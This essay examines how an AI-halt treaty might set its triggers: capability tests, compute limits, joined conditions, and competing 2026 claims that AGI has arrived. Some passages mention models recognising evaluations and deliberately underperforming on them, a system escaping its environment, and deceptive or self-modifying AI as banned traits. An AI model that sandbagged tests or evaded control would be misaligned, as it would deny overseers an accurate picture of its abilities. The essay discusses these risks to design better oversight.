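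The annex should therefore name the tasks and specify how to fit the curve. METR's main method fits a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian confirm a METR finding that using one slope for all models predicts success better on nearly every measure. A shared slope would also be harder for developers to exploit. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* notes that Grok 4 failed some tasks that take people two seconds or two minutes. Such failures flatten a model's own curve, which can shorten its 80% horizon even if it does well on long tasks, so a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold based on that horizon would have little reason to fix them.

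Even with fixed tasks, the result depends on the agent's scaffold, the software a model needs to run programs and manage its work step by step. A better scaffold can lengthen the same model's horizon. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before choosing one. As with the cognitive tests, inspectors should count the best result, and each side could propose scaffolds for them to try.

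The spending limit raises a similar problem. An agent might finish 40% of the 160-hour tasks with $5,000 of computing for each and 60% with $50,000, which would put it below the line at the lower limit and above it at the higher one. At the hourly rate in the estimate above, a human specialist would cost about $50,000 per task, so a limit of $5,000 would exempt an agent that costs no more than a person. A state that hoped to gain a military advantage from AI might spend ten times as much. The limit should probably be several times the human cost, even though this will catch some systems too expensive for ordinary business.

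A limit in dollars also becomes less strict as computing gets cheaper. A model that was legal in 2027 could exceed the threshold in 2028 because the same budget would buy more attempts. If the treaty is meant to control what systems can do, it should count that change and require inspectors to retest the strongest existing models every year. Developers would understandably want the release-day result to be final.

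The tasks would have to be kept secret from developers, who could otherwise push their models' scores up or down, as with any fixed list of tasks. METR keeps some tasks private and, for openly available models, uses only computing providers that agree not to retain the data. Secrecy would be harder to arrange between rivals, because an American inspector who ran secret tasks on a Chinese laboratory's computers would reveal them to the laboratory. The two governments could instead run the tests in a jointly guarded data centre, where developers would bring their models and inspectors would bring the tasks. Each side would write half of the tasks and check a sample of the other side's measurements of how long the tasks take people.

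A treaty would also need inspectors who could run the full set of tasks on a model before its release and publish the result without the developer's approval. METR usually publishes horizons only for public models, skips some of them, and needs at least one or two weeks for each evaluation. It examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. But METR based that judgement mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to review and edit the published summary.

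## Setting the line early enough, with compute limits as a backstop

Secret tasks and a jointly guarded data centre would make a capability test fairer, but inspectors could still test a model only after its developer had trained it. By then the developer may be using the model in its own research, and a foreign intelligence service may have copied it.

### Why capability triggers fire late

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a copy of a power company's network might have succeeded if the inspectors had used different prompts or given it better tools or more time. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

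Better scaffolding, a connection to a laboratory or more computing power can also make a model more capable after the test, without new training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rough estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold, at the same ability, by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it. If the trade also works in reverse, a model that barely passes the test could perform like one trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute once its owner uses ten times as much compute to run it.

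The strongest models may also be unreleased. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. An index based on public models could stay flat for months while the company's internal models kept improving. A strict trigger might also encourage secrecy. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that blocking only the models that auditors judge dangerous gives companies a reason not to release models or try them on tasks that could reveal danger, such as hacking.

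### Stopping now or stopping later

Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait and pause later, partly because of the uncertainty behind their low limits. They also argue that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, which takes much more intrusive inspection. If governments waited, chips would also spread, and states might build secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet.

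Westover compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Westover adds that a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, while stopping now is convincing because it requires a sacrifice. The same is presumably true of governments.

The opposing view is that an early line gives up large benefits on weak evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, in which case even a short halt could lead to many deaths. IFP, an American think tank, finds in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would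 be. It favours preparing now, partly so that a political backlash doesn't produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centres.

Halting early could also waste the pause. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that pausing too soon freezes AI at a point where safety work achieves relatively little, and stops people from learning when the critical period will come. felipecalerof prefers limits that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more. Limits on training compute can also create an "overhang". If governments suddenly lift a limit, or someone evades it, rapid progress follows and developers can catch up to where they would have been, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains.

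Both sides accept that nobody knows where the danger starts, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to stop too early or too late. Governments that stop too early lose some years of benefits but can relax the limits later. Scher and colleagues think governments that stop too late may be unable to correct the mistake.

### A lead-time budget

The lead time has to cover everything that happens between a model crossing the line and developers stopping. The table breaks this time down in months, using invented figures.

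| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | 0.5 | 3 |
| Disputing the result | 0.5 | 2 |
| Deciding to halt | 0.5 | 3 |
| Enforcing the halt | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **2** | **10** |

METR needs at least about two weeks for testing. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Scher and colleagues' draft gives a government five days to answer an inquiry. A first answer rarely ends a dispute, though, and the United States and China would then have to agree on the decision, since the draft's Executive Council acts by consensus.

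AI keeps improving between the trigger and the halt. If time horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 1.5 in two months and 6.9 in ten. With a trigger set at 160 hours, development would therefore stop at about 235 hours if governments took two months to act and 1,100 if they took ten. To stop before AI could finish a three-month project, or about 500 hours of work, governments would have to set the trigger at 340 hours if they expected to take two months and at 73 if they expected to take ten.

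A treaty could save time by making the developer stop while the dispute continues. The MIRI draft lets inspectors pause a training run if they find something alarming. If the stop were automatic when testing ended, the developer could make no further progress during the five months of dispute and decision in the slow case. But a developer whose model turned out to be legal would lose those five months, and a rival would have a reason to raise doubts about every good model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an American framework with the opposite default, in which developers may release a model if the government's evaluators miss their deadline. Under that rule, an agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines would let every model through.

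The available time could also shrink as AI takes over more research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models progress from AI that can do a company's coding (0 on its scale) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (1). With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Solving the model's equations for other points gives the following lead times.

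| Point on the scale where the trigger fires | Months since the start | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 1 |

A halfway trigger leaves enough time if governments need two months, but far too little if they need ten. Governments that need ten months would have to act when AI had covered about a seventh of the distance, when a sceptic could fairly say that nothing alarming had happened. These figures depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which IFP says people don't understand well. If the speed-up is smaller than assumed, the last stretch will take longer.

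### Compute limits

Inspectors can apply a limit on training compute before a model exists. A company has to reserve chips and plan a large run weeks or months ahead, and if the plan exceeds the limit, the company is not allowed to start. Several proposals therefore combine a definition of dangerous AI with a limit on the size of training runs.

| Proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
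|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^23 | Ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban on all training |
| Sanders–Casar summary | 10^25 | Pause |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Compulsory testing programme |

The Sanders–Casar pause would start immediately and end once the new AI department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The compute limit therefore gives the department time to prepare but doesn't settle what the department should eventually forbid.

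None of these numbers marks a known danger point. MIRI's summary says that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The limits also don't measure what a model can do. A huge model trained only to forecast the weather would exceed them, while a small model that was very good at hacking might not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that capability thresholds have a more direct link to potential hazards. That is a good reason to keep a capability test as well, though it doesn't make the test trigger any earlier.

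Compute is easy to check only if developers have to report it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no public estimates of training compute for 19 of 27 closed AI systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. A treaty's compute limits would have little effect without inspectors in the data centres.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

A compute limit becomes less strict every year, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a run of size C in t years is worth

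C × r^t

in today's terms. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. In two years, a run at their 10^24 limit would therefore equal one of 10^24 × 3² = 9 × 10^24 today. That is more than twice the roughly 4 × 10^24 that went into DeepSeek-R1.

The comparison understates the problem because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could now match R1 with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the limit.

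The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports the study's estimate that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate between twofold and sixfold a year.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the method. Its author expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

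| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 10^24 run in two years equals, today | Time until a 10^24 run equals a 4 × 10^24 run today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 7 months |
| 20 times | 4 × 10^26 | 6 months |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 4 months |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, in two years the strictest ban in these proposals would permit training runs equivalent to those at S. 2938's threshold today.

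The higher rates may not apply fully under a halt. MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute developers need to reach a level that some model has already reached. They can do this partly by training a small model on a stronger one's answers. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers trying to surpass today's best models would have no stronger model to copy, so their progress would probably be slower. But the MIRI draft leaves today's models in use, so developers could keep using them to train smaller ones.

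Limiting the size of training runs might itself slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, developers who can't train larger models will miss much of it. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

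### Why MIRI restricts research as well

The drift weakens monitoring as well as the ban. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored groups of chips. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, then after two years the same chips could match that run in just over five months. With tenfold yearly improvements, they could match it in about two weeks.

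Governments could respond by tightening the chip limit, but at a threefold yearly rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to 5 after one year and below one after two and a half. Inspectors would then have to search offices and homes. Scher and colleagues think this might be impossible and would be wrong even if it worked, so they would restrict the research that causes the drift.

They have two further reasons. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, and by one estimate the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the average rate. A similar jump could make the limits useless with little warning. Someone might also find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need.

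To check compliance, inspectors would allow medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes interviews and whistleblower programmes more practical. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI may take over algorithm research relatively early, and inspectors can't learn much from interviewing people if AI agents are coming up with the ideas.

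A less intrusive option is to limit the total compute a company uses for research, including small experiments. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes this, with a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop. Limiting total compute would slow the search for better algorithms without requiring officials to decide which ideas are dangerous, although it wouldn't stop an idea that needs hardly any compute.

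### Amodei's relative step

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a speed limit on AI improving itself, without a fixed line. A company that built a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says this wait could grow over time.

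A relative step avoids several problems with an absolute line. Negotiators would compare a model with its predecessors, so they wouldn't need a human standard or a known danger point. Better algorithms wouldn't make the rule obsolete, and the wait wouldn't stop doctors and other customers from using the new model. The wait would also give inspectors time. Sixty days would cover the quick budget above, though even 90 days would cover less than a third of the slow one.

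But the wait only delays progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The delays are short partly because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits would add at most 84 days at 14 days each, or about 18 months at 90 days each, and the company would still have built the system that a halt is supposed to prevent.

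The word "significantly" could also cause disputes. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so each two-point difference between these models represents about seven weeks of progress. A company could train a series of models, each two points better than the last, and say that none was significantly better than the one before. Comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through a full wait would prevent this.

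A rule based on dates would avoid the comparison. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier, and Westover suggests six months. Two governments can agree on a date much more easily than on an index score, but any later training would have to restart the waiting period.

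Inspectors would still need to see how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a delay on internal use requires audited reports of computing, because a company could otherwise run the new model on machines nobody monitors. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research, such as whether it includes an engineer asking the new model to fix a bug in the training software. An absolute limit on training runs avoids that question.

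## Joining several conditions in one rule

A limit on training runs and a test of ability each miss some systems that the other would catch, so most detailed proposals use more than one condition. How a rule joins its conditions can matter as much as the conditions themselves. If it uses "and", it covers only systems that meet every condition, while "or" extends it to systems that meet just one.

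### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses "and". Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He considers "human level" too ill-defined to serve as a threshold, and locates the danger where three properties meet:

- Autonomy. The system carries out many-step tasks or complex actions without much human oversight.
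- Generality. It works across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence. It matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

*Keep the Future Human* sorts AI systems into five tiers, mostly by counting how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it only drives. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any expert but does nothing else. GPT-4 was general but needed constant direction.

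| Tier | System | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Show that the risk of major harm is acceptably low, and pass independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Guarantee a low risk of major harm, and meet requirements such as a permanent off switch |
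| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. An agency could raise or lower them. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit, and 10 to 100 times what Aguirre thought the leading models of the time had used. Aguirre called the FLOP count "sort of the best thing we have" for identifying dangerously capable AI, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*.

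The running cap is the more unusual idea, since it limits how fast a system can compute. But its effect varies widely between systems. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to process text as fast as a person does, so the cap would let one run at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed. OpenAI's o3 needed about 10^20 operations per second to match a person's speed on visual puzzles, so the same cap would hold it to roughly human speed on those puzzles.

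According to the essay, definitions of prohibited development should be "as crisp as possible", but grey areas are acceptable for AI that governments merely manage. The tiers follow this approach by using exact numbers to define what is forbidden outright and vaguer properties mostly to set how much scrutiny a system gets.

Tier 3 could still work as a halt, because perhaps nobody can give the guarantee it requires. *Keep the Future Human* describes a guarantee as a stated probability and a reason to believe it, and suggests that mathematical proof may be one of the few reasons strong enough. A developer might have to show, for example, that the chance of its system escaping is below one in a million a year, and two governments could easily disagree about whether it had done so.

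Requiring all three properties narrows some disputes. If a system plainly lacks one of them, the delegations don't need to agree about the other two. The American system, for example, proves theorems and drafts contracts but loses track of a three-month project. If both sides accept that it is general and intelligent, they only have to settle whether it is autonomous, and they can measure its time horizon to help decide.

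Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to switch off. A company could make its system ask a person for permission every hour, register it in tier 2, and then let its own researchers use it without that requirement. Aguirre wants developers to leave out one of the properties, but this works only if the missing property is hard to restore. He calls some of the resulting systems "Tool AI" and would exempt developers of more limited systems from the strict liability that tier 3 developers face.

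### Specific prohibitions beside a general limit

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by staff of the campaign group ControlAI to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, joins its conditions with "or". It would limit the general intelligence of AI systems and separately forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI, whose abilities developers can't reliably predict before running it. Andrea Miotti discusses the dangers of self-improving and unbounded systems in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

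The specific prohibitions cover narrow systems that a general limit would miss, such as one that is expert in hacking, virology and AI design. The general limit covers dangers nobody thought to list. But the rule against unbounded AI may make the general limit mostly redundant. Aguirre points out that GPT-4's developers trained it only to generate text accurately, and it developed many abilities they hadn't predicted. On that ground, the rule would prohibit nearly every general-purpose model, however weak.

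The plan also calls for a "science and metrology of intelligence", meaning a reliable way to measure it, but only in the last of three phases, after countries have blocked superintelligence and built stable international institutions. Governments would have to enforce the limit on general intelligence for years before anyone knew how to measure it well.

The Sanders–Casar bill goes further in joining conditions with "or". Besides a general definition of superintelligence, it lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is hacking into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear,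 chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

The list makes the ban apply earlier than its general definition alone would, because a system could automate AI research well before it exceeded people in most domains. It also makes the ban much broader. Read literally, the bill would forbid a poker program that bluffs, because bluffing deceives humans.

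Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading AI systems already in use. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If a court accepted either description, that alone would be enough to outlaw those models. A developer could reply that "automate" means doing the whole process, which METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to manage. "Greatly accelerate" would be harder to dispute, since METR also found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research.

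The sponsors might not mind this result, since they want to pause advanced AI. But the ban on precursors would continue after the pause ends. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so an engineer who trained a model knowing it might have one of these traits could face prosecution.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The skinny bill would presumably have to reuse the existing bill's wording about automating or accelerating research, and the dispute over the word "greatly" would carry over.

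Three invented systems show how differently the proposals work.

| Invented system | Aguirre's tiers | *A Narrow Path* | Sanders–Casar precursor list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous expert in hacking, virology and AI design only | Tier 2, allowed with safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Adviser better than every expert in every field, which never acts alone | Tier 2, allowed with safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden if it can help design weapons |
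| Poker program that bluffs | Tier 1, few duties | Allowed | Forbidden on a literal reading |

Both systems in tier 2 could be extremely dangerous. Aguirre's compute caps would stop them only if they were large enough to exceed the caps. Otherwise, his safety requirements would have to address the danger.

### How joining tests changes the errors

The choice between "and" and "or" also determines which mistakes inspectors make. Suppose they have three tests for whether a system is of the kind the treaty is meant to stop. Each test has a 10% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, and the tests' errors are independent.

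If any one positive test is enough for a halt, a permitted system gets through only when all three tests are right, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27.1%. A dangerous system escapes only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1^3 of the time, or 0.1%. Requiring all three tests to be positive reverses these figures. If two of the three are enough, either kind of mistake needs at least two wrong tests:

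3 × 0.1^2 × 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8%

| Rule for a halt | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three tests | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Whether a rule should require any one, two, or all three conditions depends on how rare dangerous systems are and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If inspectors test 100 systems and two are dangerous, switching from "two of three" to "any one" would cause about 24 more false alarms and prevent 0.054 missed alarms, on average. That is worthwhile only if a missed alarm is at least 441 times as bad as a false one. Switching from "two of three" to "all three" is worthwhile only if a missed alarm is less than about 5.4 times as bad as a false one.

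Someone who thinks a missed alarm could mean human extinction will easily accept the figure of 441. But governments might not tolerate the result. A treaty that wrongly stopped 27 of every 100 systems would lose support quickly, and if a country left because of this, the treaty would no longer catch dangerous systems there.

These figures assume that every test measures the same property. Aguirre's three properties differ, so the chance of misclassifying a system depends on how many of them it has. With the same error rates for each test, a system that has all three has a 27.1% chance of escaping tier 3. A system that lacks only autonomy is wrongly placed in tier 3 when the autonomy test is wrong and the other two are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of the time. The false alarms would mostly involve the capable tools Aguirre wants companies to build.

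A long list joined by "or" produces more false positives. With six traits and a separate test for each, a system that has none of them would test positive for at least one 46.9% of the time (1 − 0.9^6) if each test had a 10% false positive rate. Anyone enforcing the Sanders–Casar list would therefore need much better tests. If each test gave a false positive only 1% of the time, the figure would fall to about 6%.

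### When the tests share a flaw

Real tests would not be independent. A model that detects an evaluation may deliberately underperform on every test. A poor scaffold can lower its scores for both autonomy and intelligence, and leaked questions can raise several scores at once.

Suppose each test is still wrong 10% of the time, but in half of those cases, or 5% of the time, a shared flaw makes all three tests wrong together. In the other 95% of cases, each test is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%.

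| Rule for a halt | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Two of three | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All three tests | 5.0% | 19.2% |

The 27.1% figures fall a little because the tests now tend to be wrong about the same systems. But the "any one" rule misses about 50 times as many dangerous systems as before, and "two of three" makes twice as many mistakes of each kind. A drafter who chose "any one" expecting it to miss only one dangerous system in a thousand would have a rule that misses one in twenty. Adding a fourth or fifth test with the same flaw would hardly help.

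A rule that joins several conditions would work better if the evidence for each one could fail for different reasons. A model can deliberately fail a test, but it can't easily change last year's electricity bills or what a company's engineers tell an inspector. A better model should do better on most tests, so scores that rise and fall together don't prove that the tests share a flaw. Inspectors would have to check whether the tests make mistakes on the same models, for example by retesting some models with much more time and better tools and counting how many of the original results were wrong together.

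### A two-stage rule, as an illustration

A treaty can use both "or" and "and" if it attaches them to different consequences. Any one measure can be enough for a warning, since inspecting a laboratory unnecessarily does little harm, but a halt can require two because wrongly stopping a whole industry would do a great deal of harm.

If inspectors used fresh tests at each stage, again with independent errors at a rate of 10%, only 0.8% of permitted systems would fail both stages (27.1% × 2.8%), and about 2.9% of dangerous systems would escape. Shared flaws would raise both figures.

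The following draft is an illustration with invented numbers. Inspectors would apply three measures to each system. They would treat any group of models that a developer runs together as one system, because otherwise a company could put autonomy in one model and broad knowledge in another, and neither would cross the threshold.

| Measure | Warning level | Halt level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on secret, jointly written tasks | 40 hours | 160 hours |
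| Fields, out of a fixed list of 20, in which the system matches the median professional | 10 | 16 |
| Speed of the developer's AI research, compared with no AI help | 2 times | 4 times |

1. If a system reaches any one warning level, inspectors enter the laboratory within 14 days. The developer may keep training and selling its systems.
2. If a system reaches any two halt levels, every party stops training more capable systems. Existing systems stay in use.
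3. If a system skips the warning and reaches two halt levels at once, the halt applies immediately.

In Aguirre's terms, the time horizon mostly measures autonomy, and the count of fields covers generality and intelligence together. The research measure comes from the first item on the Sanders–Casar list but replaces "greatly" with a number. It relies on laboratory records and interviews as well as tests, so it shouldn't share all the flaws of tests.

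Now take successive versions of the American system, with a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Date | Time horizon | Fields matched | Research speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 30 hours | 8 | 1.6 times | No action |
| April 2027 | 53 hours | 9 | 1.9 times | Warning, inspections begin |
| July 2027 | 95 hours | 11 | 2.5 times | Inspections continue |
| October 2027 | 170 hours | 12 | 3.2 times | One halt level reached |
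| January 2028 | 302 hours | 13 | 4.1 times | Two halt levels reached, halt begins |

In January 2028 the Americans could still say that their system falls short of professionals in seven fields, including office management, but under the draft they would still have to halt. If the treaty required all three measures to be met, they could continue development until the system matched professionals in three more fields. If it required only one, they would have had to stop in October.

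The warning comes nine months before the halt. Inspectors could use that time to learn how the laboratory works, test better scaffolds and settle arguments about method while no laboratory is being told to close. Because the warning doesn't stop development, nine months would still be too short for governments that needed ten months to act after the halt level was reached. They would also have to lower the halt levels.

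The research measure is the hardest of the three to determine. Nobody can observe how fast a company would have worked without AI, so inspectors would have to estimate it from old projects, controlled trials and what the staff say. If they put the measure at 3.9 instead of 4.1 for January 2028, the halt would not begin. A developer would also have a reason to keep poor records. To counter this, the treaty could count a measure as met whenever the developer withholds the evidence for it. A company that refused to show its research logs in October 2027 would then reach the second halt level three months early.

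## Judging claims that AGI has already arrived

The draft rule assumes that no system has reached the halt levels when the treaty takes effect. A treaty that only required a halt "when AGI arrives" couldn't assume this, because in 2026 several prominent people announced that AGI was already here and others just as prominent said it wasn't.

### The claims

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He doesn't seem to have said which definition. He also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it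 a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Astra doesn't appear to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, since it matched professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. No authority had to check Brockman's claim, because American review of new models is voluntary and Europe has no check before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

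Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) links the declaration to Astra's launch. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that it was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents and said an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. He came no closer than that to giving a standard for AGI. In August he told investors that the milestone made little sense and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Google DeepMind's scheme classifies a system that is good only at certain tasks as narrow, however well it performs them.

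Forrester, a research firm, set its criteria before judging whether AGI had arrived. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. A year later it judged that Astra built tools well, learned only within a single session, and collaborated unreliably. It concluded that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent". But Forrester's first stage of AGI requires only supervised work in one domain, so a system could count as "competent AGI" without the generality and autonomy that Forrester's own definition requires.

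The most careful case came in early 2026, before Astra, in the *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues. They argue that people have general intelligence although nobody is perfect or can do every cognitive task, so it's unfair to demand more of a machine. They also argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence:

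- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think leading models had already reached the first two. Most people would fail the second.

The article's definition of AGI doesn't require a system to have goals of its own. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the article's comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be highly autonomous. One Daily Nous reader objected that the article defines AGI by what humans can do, then accuses critics of bias when they ask for things humans do with their bodies. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the article for slipping from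 "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters for a treaty because nearly every adult has general intelligence, and few halt proposals are about machines with the abilities of one ordinary adult.

### The denials

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a reply to Chen and colleagues by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. The three hold to an older definition from 2007, the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and take this to include coping with situations that nobody prepared the system for. They argue that high benchmark scores show little about this ability because companies can train for benchmarks.

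They also argue that two minds can reach the same answer in different ways. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. This is a reason to distrust test scores as a guide to real-world behaviour when deciding whether to halt development. But a system that works differently from people can still be dangerous, for example if it designs a virus by an unfamiliar method.

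Some of their evidence has aged badly, though their doubts about reliability outside tests have held up better. They play down AI's solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure rather than deep. That objection does not apply to the computer-checked, AI-assisted proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Kelly and colleagues mention.

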